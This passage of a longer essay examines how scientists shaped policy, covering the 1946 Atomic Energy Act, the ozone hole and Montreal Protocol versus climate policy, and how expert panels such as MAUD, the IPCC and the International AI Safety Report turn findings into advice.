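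The Senate meanwhile set up a special committee under Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut. Advised by the physicist Edward Condon, its members spent much of November and December studying physics and the possible uses of atomic energy. Legislators rarely give technical results such patient attention. On 20 December McMahon introduced his own bill, which put five full-time civilian commissioners in charge. Groves objected to its weak security provisions and to civilian custody of the weapons, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The Senate passed the bill on 1 June 1946, and Truman signed it on 1 August.

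### How much credit the scientists deserve

In *Our History*, the Federation (FAS) describes itself as "instrumental" in passing the act. Outsiders also thought the movement was significant. The museum reports that a legal scholar writing in 1948 called the scientists a major political factor in the legislation. The historian Donald Strickland, whom Garisto quotes, thought the movement was perhaps the only sustained political activity by scientists as such in world history. Alice Kimball Smith's *A peril and a hope* (1965), the standard account, says the movement's main points were that no country could keep a monopoly on the bomb, that no effective defence existed, and that an arms race would probably destroy civilisation.

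The scientists probably deserve most of the credit for stopping the May-Johnson bill. Its hearings were already over when they began to protest, and Truman changed his mind about it within two months. It helped that May had annoyed people by rushing the bill, and that Truman's assistant John Snyder gave the president a list of its faults. But nobody else in Washington could contradict Groves on how much secrecy physics research could withstand.

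The scientists had less influence on the final act. After news of a spying case broke in February 1946, Congress toughened McMahon's bill. It added a committee through which the military could advise the commission and changed one section's title from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information", according to *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The act put civilians in charge, as the scientists had wanted, but kept much of the secrecy they had feared.

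The act also cut off Britain, which had helped build the bomb. In 1952 McMahon told Winston Churchill that the act would not have passed if the senators had seen the wartime agreement between the two governments. The senators had studied the physics for months, but this diplomatic agreement had been kept from them.

### The failure of international control

Drueding writes that international control was the goal the scientists most wanted and least understood how to pursue. They began well in March 1946, when Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power authority, endorsed a plan that Oppenheimer had largely shaped. An international agency would control the raw materials and the dangerous stages of production, so that no country could make a bomb while claiming only to make electricity. Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reproduces the plan's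 admission that it would speed up the end of the American monopoly, which its writers thought would end soon anyway.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report left out enforcement to avoid suggesting distrust of the Soviet Union. Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. According to OSTI's *International Control*, Baruch insisted on "immediate and certain" punishment for violators and on denying permanent members of the Security Council a veto over it. He presented the plan on 14 June, and Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, countered with a proposal to ban the possession, production and use of atomic weapons.

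Each side's proposal suited its own position. Baruch's plan let the United States keep its bombs until the controls worked, while other countries opened their mines and factories. Gromyko's required the United States to give up its bombs and rely on promises. The United Nations Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to the press report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. But the plan went next to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and the negotiators gave up after a few more years of talks.

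Baruch made the plan harder for the Soviet Union to accept, and some people blame him for its failure. But the Franck Report had also demanded real controls and said that any attempt to impede the inspectors should count as leaving the agreement. Von Hippel and Yoshida doubt that even a demonstration and an offer of control would have overcome Stalin's paranoia. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, about as soon as Franck's committee had predicted.

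Neither the American nor the Soviet government doubted that the bomb worked, but the scientists could lobby only the American one. In Washington they could find a sympathetic senator, recruit women's clubs and ask for another day of hearings. American public opinion had little effect on Moscow.

### The Bikini tests

In July 1946, while the commission was discussing Baruch's plan, the US Navy exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific to test their effect on a fleet of empty warships. It invited foreign observers and many reporters. The tests looked a lot like the demonstration that Franck's committee had wanted, a nuclear explosion on a remote island in front of other countries' representatives. But the United States had already bombed two cities, and it did not appear ready to renounce a weapon while testing how to fight with it.

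The first bomb missed its aiming point and left most of the ships afloat, which disappointed some reporters who had expected the fleet to vanish. The second, exploded underwater, drenched the ships in radioactive water, and crews couldn't scrub off the contamination. This result was more alarming but much harder to see in a photograph, and a layman needed a specialist to explain why a floating ship was unusable.

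The reporters' disappointment is only weak evidence that the public became less afraid. After Sputnik, polls showed that newspapers had been a poor guide to public opinion, and the same could be true here. For the reporters, at least, the second demonstration weakened the message of the first. They compared what they saw with what they had been led to expect, and scientists had spent the previous winter warning that the bomb could end civilisation.

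### The same bomb, four policies

By August the explosions had settled whether the bomb would work. In March 1945, when an official warned President Roosevelt that Bush and Conant might have sold him "a lemon", Stimson could reply only with a list of eminent physicists working on the project. The bomb also forced Congress to take up atomic energy, and McMahon's committee met almost daily for five months, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center.

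The existence of the bomb did not settle what policy Congress should adopt. The scientists' movement had the slogan "NO SECRET; NO DEFENSE; WORLD CONTROL!" The first two parts were technical forecasts, on which physicists deserved a hearing, but the third was a policy that didn't follow from them. A country that expected its rivals to have the bomb soon and had no defense against it might reasonably seek a treaty, but it might also build more bombs than anyone else and threaten to retaliate. Bush accepted that every country would want to match the United States and concluded that the times demanded "a strong United States". TIME's *In a Locked Room* reports that Edwin Johnson, the Senate sponsor of the May-Johnson bill, asked why anyone who thought the bomb could be outlawed didn't go further and outlaw war.

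People who knew the most about the bomb disagreed in the same way. Oppenheimer supported the May-Johnson bill and also shaped the plan to hand atomic materials to an international agency. In June 1945 his four-man panel saw no acceptable alternative to using the bomb. In August, he told Stimson on the panel's behalf that the nation's safety could not rest mainly on its scientific or technical strength, but only on "making future wars impossible".

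Congress ended up with civilian control, much secrecy and a growing arsenal. In History News Network's *On the Eve of Destruction*, a critic of the arms race argues that both parties have supported spending billions of dollars on nuclear weapons ever since.

The scientists' influence didn't last, although the physics they had explained to the senators was still correct. From 1947 many participants in the movement had trouble getting security clearances, and Condon faced hearings before the House Committee on Un-American Activities. Their critics had always asked them to stick to established scientific facts, and the movement's own memos eventually told members to label their political opinions as such. By 1950 financial and political troubles had more or less shut the movement down.

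## Why the ozone hole moved governments faster than climate evidence

Unlike the atomic scientists forty years earlier, scientists who worried about the ozone layer got the international agreement they wanted. In May 1985 three British researchers reported that much of the ozone over their Antarctic station was disappearing every spring. In September 1987 governments meeting in Montreal agreed to halve their use of the chemicals that many chemists suspected of destroying it. Diplomats had been arguing about the chemicals for years before the discovery, and proof of what caused the hole came just after the signing. The two dates therefore don't prove, as people often claim, that a dramatic enough discovery will make governments act.

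### How chlorine destroys ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. It makes up less than one part per million of the atmosphere. Most of it lies more than six miles up, in the stratosphere, where it absorbs ultraviolet rays that damage DNA and cause skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are artificial compounds that manufacturers began using in the 1930s in refrigerators and later put in air conditioners, foam and spray cans. They don't burn or poison anyone, and nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they slowly drift up to the stratosphere. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out what would happen there:

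1. Strong ultraviolet light breaks a chlorine atom (Cl) off a CFC molecule.
2. The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and leaves ordinary oxygen: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
3. The resulting chlorine monoxide (ClO) meets a loose oxygen atom and gives up its own: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

The chlorine atom can then return to step 2, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. But chlorine usually soon ends up in hydrogen chloride or chlorine nitrate, which don't destroy ozone. Chemists therefore expected ozone to decline slowly over many decades.

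Antarctica is different because its winters are so cold. A ring of strong winds keeps warmer air out, and below about −78°C thin clouds of ice and nitric acid form in the stratosphere. On the surface of the cloud particles, two harmless chlorine compounds react and release chlorine gas: HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃. The clouds also take up the nitrogen that would otherwise recapture the chlorine. Ozone survives until the sun returns in September and splits the chlorine gas into atoms. The low sun produces few loose oxygen atoms for ClO to react with, but two ClO molecules can pair up instead. Sunlight then splits the pair and frees both chlorine atoms. Each cycle turns two ozone molecules into three molecules of ordinary oxygen. Later in the spring, warmer air breaks through the winds and fills the hole. The Arctic stratosphere is usually too warm for so many clouds, so it loses much less ozone.

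In 1985 nobody had worked out the part that the clouds play.

### The measurements at Halley

British scientists had measured ozone at the Halley research station since the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58. The October average was about 300 Dobson units until the early 1970s, and by 1984 it had fallen below 200. A hundred Dobson units is enough ozone to make a layer one millimetre thick at sea-level pressure.

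*Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, 1985) pointed out that the latest models predicted only small changes in ozone for at least a decade, and that people often applied these predictions to the whole world although the models represented the atmosphere at 30° north. It suggested that chlorine was responsible for the losses, but got the details of the chemistry wrong.

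Jonathan Shanklin, who had worked through the data, at first thought the ozone loss was "peculiar to Antarctica, and only of scientific interest", as he told UKRI, the British research funding agency, for *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*. An AI that knew nothing about people could have made the same measurements, but it would have had no way of learning that others might care. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the Montreal Protocol, told a Senate committee in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that the group also hesitated because the figures looked too fantastic.

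American and Japanese satellites had been passing over Antarctica for years, but Benedick told the senators that their computers automatically rejected any ozone reading far below what the models allowed. NASA scientists recall instead that their software marked readings below 180 Dobson units as probable errors but kept them. They noticed the cluster over Antarctica when they reviewed these readings, but the American station at the South Pole was reporting normal values, which later turned out to be wrong. The satellites had recorded the ozone loss, but the scientists' expectations delayed them in believing it.

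When NASA scientists went back to their satellite data, they could show much more than one British instrument had. The October ozone minimum over Antarctica had fallen by 40% between 1979 and 1985. According to RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, a result is far more powerful when several independent records show it. Satellite maps also let people see a loss that was invisible from the ground.

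### What happened before and after the discovery

| Date | Event | What scientists could show at the time |
|---|---|---|
| June 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish their theory | Chemical reasoning, but no measured loss |
| March 1978 | The United States bans CFCs in most spray cans | The same, with more research behind it |
| March 1985 | Governments sign the Vienna Convention | Forecasts of a slow loss |
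| May 1985 | Farman's group publishes the Halley figures | A large loss each spring, cause unknown |
| September 1987 | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol | Several competing explanations of the hole |
| About two weeks later | Scientists announce the first results of research flights over Antarctica | High chlorine and the worst ozone loss yet |
| March 1988 | The Ozone Trends Panel reports | CFCs cause the hole, and ozone has also thinned over the northern hemisphere |
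| June 1990 | Governments meeting in London agree to end CFC use by 2000 | The same, with further confirmation |

American shoppers and regulators acted on the ozone theory before the hole was discovered. Newspapers covered the theory heavily, and shoppers cut their purchases of spray cans by more than half before any regulation took effect. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the law professor Cass Sunstein reports that the ban then cut aerosol production by nearly 95% at little cost. Some people will act on a theory if it is well publicised and requires only a small sacrifice, such as switching to a different kind of deodorant.

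European governments would not act on the American evidence, which their officials thought speculative. Their public was fairly indifferent, and their chemical companies exported a lot of CFCs. The United States was proposing that other countries copy its spray-can ban, which would have cost Americans nothing. The two sides were still deadlocked in 1984. The Vienna Convention, signed two months before the Halley paper was published, committed governments to research, monitoring and cooperation. It disappointed many people because it contained no controls, according to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*.

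### How much the hole did

Benedick thinks the hole provided little evidence at Montreal. He told the senators that during the negotiations most scientists had considered it an anomaly, because it didn't fit the models and might have had natural causes. Thirty years of measurements elsewhere had shown no significant loss of ozone, and the available records showed a decrease in ultraviolet radiation at ground level. In his view, the treaty was remarkable because governments accepted real costs to prevent a harm that was still theoretical.

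Benedick had a motive for this account, since the negotiators deserve more credit if they acted on weak evidence. But the treaty's terms support him. The governments agreed to cut CFCs by half, a compromise between the American proposal of a 95% cut and the European proposal of a freeze. Calculations suggested that halving would keep ozone losses minimal. Negotiators who believed CFCs were already destroying 40% of the ozone over a continent would hardly have settled for a 50% cut.

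Other accounts give the hole much more credit. According to *The ozone story*, a comparison with the climate debate, the stalemate over CFCs ended only after the discovery of the hole and of irrefutable evidence. Sunstein quotes two political scientists' view that the hole "dramatically transformed the politics of the international negotiations as well as the science". The timing fits. DuPont, the largest producer, came out in favour of international limits in 1986, and in 1987 the US Senate voted 80–2 to ask President Reagan for strong action. American officials had also been warning since early 1985 that ozone might suddenly collapse, and European leaders had accused them of scaremongering. That accusation must have been harder to repeat after the hole showed that such a collapse was possible.

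However, governments did not all react to the hole in the same way. British scientists had discovered it, but the British government went on resisting strict controls until Montreal, largely to protect Imperial Chemical Industries, a major producer. In 1985 the government stopped paying for some of the ozone research in Antarctica. American chemical manufacturers, who also opposed controls, paid instead because they wanted an answer either way, as Benedick told the American Physical Society in 2001. Wardle, Kerr and McElroy write in a Canadian government summary that countries reacted most strongly where the press was interested and environmental groups were vocal. The hole probably increased public pressure, but mostly where people were already organised to apply it.

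The dates best support a third view, that the hole mattered most after Montreal. While negotiators were finishing the treaty, scientists were flying a converted U-2 spy plane from Chile into the hole. On 16 September 1987, the day of the signing, its instruments recorded chlorine monoxide rising steeply at the edge of the hole while ozone fell in almost a mirror image, a pattern that natural air movements could not easily explain. The Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists convened by NASA, then reviewed the evidence and concluded that CFCs were responsible for the hole. It also found that ozone had thinned slightly over North America, Europe, the Soviet Union, China and Japan between 1969 and 1986.

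Sunstein lists the panel's report among the assessments that helped to bring about the Montreal Protocol, but NOAA's chronology of treaties and assessments shows that the report came out six months after the treaty was agreed. The US Senate had unanimously approved the treaty on 14 March, a day before the report appeared. The report did influence what governments did next. In London they replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out, and in later years they extended the list of controlled chemicals from eight to more than 90. The European Community, which had resisted a 50% cut three years earlier, now wanted a firm date for ending CFCs altogether.

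The hole was one of several reasons governments acted. The thinning over populated countries was arguably more frightening, and ICI had realised it could make money from substitutes. But the hole had shown that the forecasts behind the Montreal Protocol could be badly wrong. Chlorine over Antarctica had risen to more than three times its natural level of 0.6 parts per billion with no apparent effect, and then ozone collapsed once the concentration passed about two parts per billion. With chlorine already at three and rising, a cut that only stabilised it would have made the hole permanent. Governments could act on this because they could revise an existing treaty.

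### Comparing ozone with climate change

The science of climate change is much older than the science of ozone depletion. Sunstein dates it to an 1896 paper, yet governments did not agree to binding limits on greenhouse gases until the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which the United States never ratified. Writers usually explain the contrast by listing features that ozone had and climate change lacked.

One reason the ozone hole moved governments faster is that its signal was visible and sudden. In The New Republic's *What the Ozone Scare Can and Can't Teach Us*, the sociologist Riley Dunlap says that nobody could technically see the hole but that computer maps made it easy to show. The hole also came back every spring. *A hole in the sky* (Harrison and Shallcross, 2010) reports that the hole of September 2008 covered over 27 million square kilometres, which NASA regarded as only moderately large.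 Global warming got a similar signal from the American drought of 1988, when public attention caught up with scientists' claims, according to Ungar (1992), in *The Rise and (Relative) Decline of Global Warming as a Social Problem*. But the drought ended and attention faded. Benedick also blames campaigners. Magazines had shown the Empire State Building half under water, and when the next few summers were normal, the exaggeration made it easier for industry to dismiss the problem.

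Ozone loss also threatened people personally. Three years before Molina and Rowland's paper, scientists had estimated that losing 1% of the ozone would cause 7,000 more cases of skin cancer a year. Susan Solomon, who helped to explain the hole, says in Science News' *Contrasting the concerns over climate and ozone loss* that people understood this message. The hole itself threatened few of them because it opened over Antarctica, so scientists and journalists had to connect the loss measured there with a predicted harm at home. Not everyone was convinced. *Wolf!*, David Brooks's editorial in the journal *Oceanography*, describes people asking why they should worry when even pessimistic forecasts would only raise ultraviolet levels in northern countries to those already found at the equator.

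A simple metaphor helped the public understand the threat to the ozone layer. In *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* (2000), the sociologist Sheldon Ungar argued that specialised knowledge grows faster than anyone can follow, so the public learns about a scientific threat only if it seems immediate and fits ideas from popular culture. The ozone layer was described as a shield with a hole in it. As Vice's *Finding the Right Metaphor for Apocalypse* explains, anyone who had watched *Star Trek* knew what happens to a spaceship when its shields go down. Climate change had no comparable image, and Ungar thought it was stuck in a "public limbo".

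Ungar's explanation is plausible for the United States, but having many metaphors for a problem doesn't mean people understand it. Meira Cartea (2016) reports in *Is there a hole in the ozone layer of your climate change?* that eight out of ten Spaniards wrongly believe the ozone hole is the main physical cause of climate change. The image was so vivid that people applied it to the wrong problem. The image also doesn't explain why Europeans, who saw the same maps, cared less than Americans during the 1980s.

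The other features concern who would have to pay. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, including DuPont, ICI, Atochem in France and Hoechst in Germany, and by the late 1980s they expected substitutes. Greenhouse gases come from nearly everything that burns fuel. Daniel Magraw, an environmental lawyer who replied to Sunstein, thinks Sunstein underestimated how much this difference matters. Magraw (2008) points out that far more activities cause climate change and that stopping it takes much broader measures.

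In the 1970s, CFC manufacturers ran an aggressive publicity campaign against ozone controls, and a DuPont executive told senators that the theory was "purely speculative". *The Skeptics vs. the Ozone Hole* describes techniques that sceptics used to distort the evidence, many of which reappeared in the climate debate. But in the ozone case, the main companies later changed sides. Conservative think tanks in the United States kept up their campaign against climate policy through the 1990s. *Challenging Global Warming as a Social Problem* (McCright and Dunlap, 2000) found that they claimed the evidence was weak, warming would be beneficial, and the proposed remedies would do more harm than good. Companies that expect to make money from the remedy have little reason to pay for such arguments.

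### What each treaty was worth to the United States

Sunstein thinks the costs and benefits, as Americans saw them at the time, explain most of the difference. His Montreal figures come from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and are in 1985 dollars. His Kyoto figures come from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer and are in 1990 dollars.

| | Benefits to the United States | Costs to the United States | Benefit per dollar spent |
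|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, if other countries joined | $3,575 billion | $21 billion | $170 |
| Montreal's limits, if the United States acted alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion | $65 |
| Kyoto, if other countries joined | $12 billion | $325 billion | 4 cents |
| Kyoto's limits, if the United States acted alone | $0 | $325 billion | Nothing |

By the EPA's estimates, the United States would benefit from giving up CFCs even if no other country did. The benefits were mostly avoided deaths. The EPA expected skin cancer caused by ozone loss to kill more than five million Americans by 2165 without controls, and 200,000 if every country halved its CFC use. In 1987 the Reagan administration was divided over the Montreal Protocol until the Council of Economic Advisers found that the benefits far exceeded the costs, whether it used the industry's cost estimates or the EPA's.

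Sunstein's best evidence is that countries swapped sides between the two issues. The United States led on ozone under a Republican president with little interest in the environment, but resisted limits on greenhouse gases under both parties. In 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that would seriously harm the economy or that exempted developing countries. Britain obstructed the ozone talks but became a leader on climate. When it agreed at Kyoto to cut emissions 8% from 1990 levels, it had already cut them by 5%. Costs explain these reversals better than national character or party politics do.

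The figures deserve less trust than the pattern. The EPA favoured controls, and most of the deaths it counted lay many decades ahead, so the total depended on valuing distant lives almost as highly as present ones. Sunstein also gives rough worldwide figures, based on a 1997 Canadian study, which put the benefits up to 2060 at about $1.1 trillion and the costs at $235 billion. The benefits still far exceed the costs, but the ratio is about five to one instead of 170 to one. Magraw doubts that cost-benefit analysis is reliable for this sort of problem.

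The Kyoto figures measure the effects of one weak treaty and are a poor measure of the dangers of climate change. Nordhaus and Boyer estimated that Kyoto would reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100, because it asked rich countries for small cuts and developing countries for none. They put the worldwide cost of climate change at about $4 trillion, and others have put it much higher. A treaty that prevented most of that damage would show much larger benefits in the table, although it would also cost more. The Senate's demand that developing countries accept limits on the same schedule would have ruled out the Montreal Protocol too. An Indian diplomat had told Benedick that ozone was a "rich man's problem" needing a rich man's solution, and developing countries joined in large numbers after the treaty gave them ten extra years to comply and other governments offered them money.

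Sunstein's argument depends little on the ozone hole. The EPA based its estimate of the benefits of controls on forecasts of worldwide ozone loss, which it expected to reach 15.7% by 2050 without them, and the costs were low because substitutes were available. He does think the hole gave senators and citizens who never read a cost-benefit study a rough idea that the danger was serious. That seems a fair estimate of what it contributed at Montreal. The hole was not enough in Britain, where the costs looked higher.

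CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, as the international ozone assessment of 1986 had warned, but governments phased them out to protect the ozone layer and prevent skin cancer. They later couldn't agree to give up greenhouse gases for the sake of the climate. The Montreal Protocol has nevertheless done a lot for the climate, and IGSD's *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025) credits it with delaying climate tipping points.

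## How expert panels turn findings into advice governments use

Governments tightened the ozone treaty after the Ozone Trends Panel had reviewed the evidence. The panel was an expert assessment body, a group of specialists who review technical evidence and report to decision makers. Findings often go unused until such a group takes them up, and sometimes they go unused even then. The first good evidence that an atomic bomb was practical went unused both before and after a group took it up.

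### From a memorandum to the Manhattan Project

By 1939 physicists knew that splitting uranium atoms releases energy, but most thought a bomb was impossible because it seemed to need tons of uranium. The French physicist Francis Perrin had calculated that the critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction, was about 40 tonnes. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated the critical mass of pure uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium, and got less than a kilogram. They were refugees at the University of Birmingham, free to work on uranium because, as enemy aliens, they couldn't work on radar. In their memorandum, they warned that a five-kilogram bomb would equal several thousand tons of dynamite.

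Mark Oliphant, who ran their laboratory, took the memorandum to Henry Tizard, a government scientific adviser who had put the odds against a bomb at 100,000 to 1. Within weeks Britain had a committee on the subject, later called MAUD. Over the next fifteen months it coordinated research at four universities, which corrected and extended the memorandum:

- Frisch and Peierls had relied on a French estimate of how easily neutrons split uranium-235. American measurements gave a lower value, which raised the critical mass to about eight kilograms.
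- George Kistiakowsky, a chemist in the United States, argued that a nuclear bomb would do little damage because it would waste its energy heating the air. Peierls, Geoffrey Taylor and others worked out how the blast would spread and refuted him.
- Franz Simon's group at Oxford designed a plant to separate uranium-235, with 18,000 separation units on 40 acres, and estimated its cost, workforce and power supply.

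The committee finished its report in July 1941. It began by telling officials that its members had started "with more skepticism than belief". It said that 25 pounds of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT, that a plant would cost about £5 million, and that a bomb could be ready in as little as two years. For comparison, it cited the 1917 explosion that wrecked part of Halifax, Nova Scotia. Britain started a bomb project soon afterward.

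The United States also had the committee's minutes and reports but hadn't acted on them. An American review in May had supported a bigger uranium effort but hardly discussed how to build a bomb. Oliphant flew over in late August, officially to discuss radar, and discovered that Lyman Briggs, chairman of the American uranium committee, had locked the papers in his safe without showing them to his colleagues. Oliphant told Briggs's committee to work only on the bomb, and said it would cost $25 million, which Britain couldn't afford. He also visited Ernest Lawrence, who alerted Arthur Compton and James Conant. Conant received the final MAUD report on 3 October. Six days later Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research agency, briefed President Roosevelt, who told him to find out whether a bomb could be built and at what price.

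Frisch and Peierls contributed the central calculation, and the MAUD Committee tested it and estimated what a bomb would cost and when it could be ready. Oliphant, who added no physics, found out who was ignoring the report and took its message to people who would listen. Bush could get a meeting with the president. The historian Margaret Gowing thought the committee's work brought the American project forward by only some months, but that a few months can change history.

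The report also reached Moscow, though nobody in the British project was lobbying for it there. Soviet spies passed on the committee's findings, and after the secret police obtained the final report in 1943, Stalin ordered a small bomb programme. A well-written report can therefore help persuade a government without its authors' involvement, although Stalin also had advocates at home, including the physicist Georgy Flyorov, who had written to him in 1942 to urge a Soviet project.

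### What panels do

In preparing its report, the MAUD Committee did four things that most expert panels do. It chose its question, whether a bomb could be ready during the war, and put nuclear power in a separate report because it would come too late. It also weighed conflicting studies, said how confident it was, and gave its findings in pounds and months for officials who couldn't follow the physics.

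Panels rarely do all this alone. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization*, a qualitative study, describes the agency's staff as go-betweens. They help scientists reach and present a consensus, and they help decision makers consider it and accept or reject it.

### Approving a summary line by line

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988, has the most elaborate procedure of any such body. It does no research of its own. Volunteer scientists assess what others have published, and the report passes through several rounds of checking:

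1. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and experts and governments comment on the second. The IPCC (2024) requires the authors to answer every comment in writing, and it later publishes the answers.
2. Governments send written comments on the final draft of the Summary for Policymakers, the short version meant for officials.
3. Government delegates meet the authors and approve the summary line by line. They accept the long report underneath as a whole, without debating each sentence.

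According to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*, authors base their stated confidence in a finding on the strength of the evidence and how far the literature agrees. They also use a fixed probability scale, on which "likely" means at least a 66% chance and "very likely" at least 90%. An official who has learned the scale can compare the probability of a claim about sea level with that of a claim about rainfall without understanding the science behind either.

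Line-by-line approval makes it hard for governments to dispute the science later. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chairman, said in 2009 that the world's governments had approved the latest report and "therefore have full ownership of its contents". Even so, in December 2018, two months after governments had approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a UN climate conference "welcome" the report.

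Governments can also weaken the summary they approve. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* relays an account of the session that approved the IPCC's most recent synthesis report. Finland wanted the summary to call fossil fuels the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia objected and the line was left out. The long report still contained the evidence, but far fewer people read it. The summaries are the IPCC's most widely circulated products, and ministers use sentences from them in speeches, as *The Politics of Approval* points out.

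The authors, however, decide whether a government's proposed amendment is scientifically correct, according to Climate Service Center Germany's *IPCC AR6 made easy*. So in principle a government can get a true sentence removed but can't get a false one inserted. This arrangement is sensible if the summary's main purpose is to give negotiators facts that none of them will contest, but poor if the purpose is to alarm people.

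### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

David Cash, William Clark and their colleagues studied why governments use some assessments and ignore others in fisheries, farming, water management and weather forecasting. In *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) they concluded that technical information is more likely to influence action if its users find it salient, credible and legitimate. An earlier working paper by Cash, Clark and colleagues, *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), gives examples of each.

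Information is salient if it bears on a choice somebody has to make. The Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s was not salient to the governments that had signed the biodiversity convention. They had little interest in the questions its scientists asked, so they mostly ignored it.

Information is credible when its users think it meets scientific standards, which they usually judge by who did the work and how. The Pacific ENSO Applications Center forecasts the effects of El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that shifts rainfall, for islands such as Guam and Samoa. Its users trust the forecasts partly because local managers supply some of the data, and because the forecasts concern things they know, such as the flow of a particular river.

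An assessment is legitimate if those affected think the process was fair to them. In the IPCC's early years, participants from developing countries objected that the panel had too few of their scientists and took too little account of their views, a complaint that better climate models would not have resolved.

The three qualities can conflict. Inviting officials to help choose the questions makes an assessment more relevant, but can make the science look political. In southwest Nebraska, where farmers were draining an aquifer, a local water manager and a county farm adviser acted as brokers. Farmers and state officials listed what they wanted to know, such as what would happen if the state capped pumping or if farmers switched from corn to wheat. Federal and university scientists then built a computer model and had it peer-reviewed. In parts of Texas over the same aquifer, managers wanted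 to limit pumping in the late 1990s, but they had no such links with scientists and lacked the evidence to convince their constituents.

This evidence comes from case studies, and the theory is hard to test because salience, credibility and legitimacy are users' perceptions. A researcher who knows that an assessment failed can usually find somebody who thought it lacked one of them. Cash and his colleagues also admit that they have no formula for balancing the three. Still, the framework can help scientists avoid the natural mistake of assuming that accurate findings are enough to influence policy.

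The political scientist Peter Haas put more weight on the experts. In 1992 he described "epistemic communities", networks of professionals who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for testing those beliefs, and a view of what governments should do about it. Officials turn to these experts for advice when they are uncertain, and some of the experts get government jobs. In his work on the Mediterranean, Haas found that governments did the most to control pollution where marine scientists and ecologists had established themselves in environment ministries. Algeria at first regarded pollution control as a rich country's concern but came to support it.

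Haas's account explains how the same advice can reach many governments at once, which Cash and his colleagues leave open. The direction of influence is less clear, since a government that already wants to control pollution is more likely to hire ecologists. A community of experts that agrees on the remedy as well as the cause is also easy to accuse of advocacy. Some treaty bodies try to keep questions about the cause separate from questions about the remedy, as when the Montreal Protocol's parties asked separate panels to assess substitutes for CFCs.

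### The International AI Safety Report

At a summit in Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, governments agreed to commission a comparable shared review of the evidence on AI. According to the UK government (2025), Britain, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to lead it, and provides the secretariat until governments agree on a permanent home. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

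*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a process with much less government control than the IPCC's. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominate an advisory panel, but the panel gives "technical feedback only". The writers have full discretion over the text, and no government approves it line by line, so they don't have to bargain over wording. However, no government has endorsed the findings either. The panel's list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based.

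The *International AI Safety Report* deals with disagreement mainly by reporting it. Contributors to the first edition (2025) wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". The second edition reports that some economists expect new jobs to offset those lost to AI, while others expect a large fall in employment and wages. It also presents four OECD scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. This is honest, but officials who want to wait can cite the stagnation scenario, and those who want to act can cite the acceleration one.

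Governments face what Bengio and his colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may lock in measures that don't work, and if they wait for firm evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. A yearly report can't fully avoid this problem. The 2026 edition covers research published before December 2025, so anyone consulting it that autumn was reading about systems nearly a year old.

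There is modest evidence that governments have used the report. British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to the 2026 edition, and the Indian minister singled out "if-then" safety commitments, in which a company states in advance what it will do if its system becomes dangerous. *International AI safety report 2026*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, summarises the findings and names the Australian on the panel. These documents are evidence that officials received the report and thought it worth endorsing, but not that it changed a decision, as the MAUD report did.

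### Whether translation is advocacy

One objection is that experts cannot turn findings into advice neutrally. Roger Pielke, a political scientist, warned in *The Honest Broker* (2007) about "stealth issue advocacy", in which experts claim to present only the science while using it to promote a policy they favour. He thought experts should either advocate openly or set out a range of options and let politicians choose.

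Daniel Sarewitz went further in 2004, arguing that science on a contested subject produces so many legitimate findings, from so many disciplines, that each side can build a credible case for what it already wants. More research can therefore make the dispute worse. Anyone who summarizes the research has to choose among those findings, and in Sarewitz's view that choice always reflects someone's values.

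The 2026 AI report is an example of what worries him. It makes no policy recommendations, but Bengio and his colleagues narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI's abilities. The 2025 edition had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. They made the change after wide consultation and expect other bodies, such as a UN panel, to cover the wider effects. Even so, a minister who reads only this report will think more about biological weapons than about discrimination, and no experiment could show that she should.

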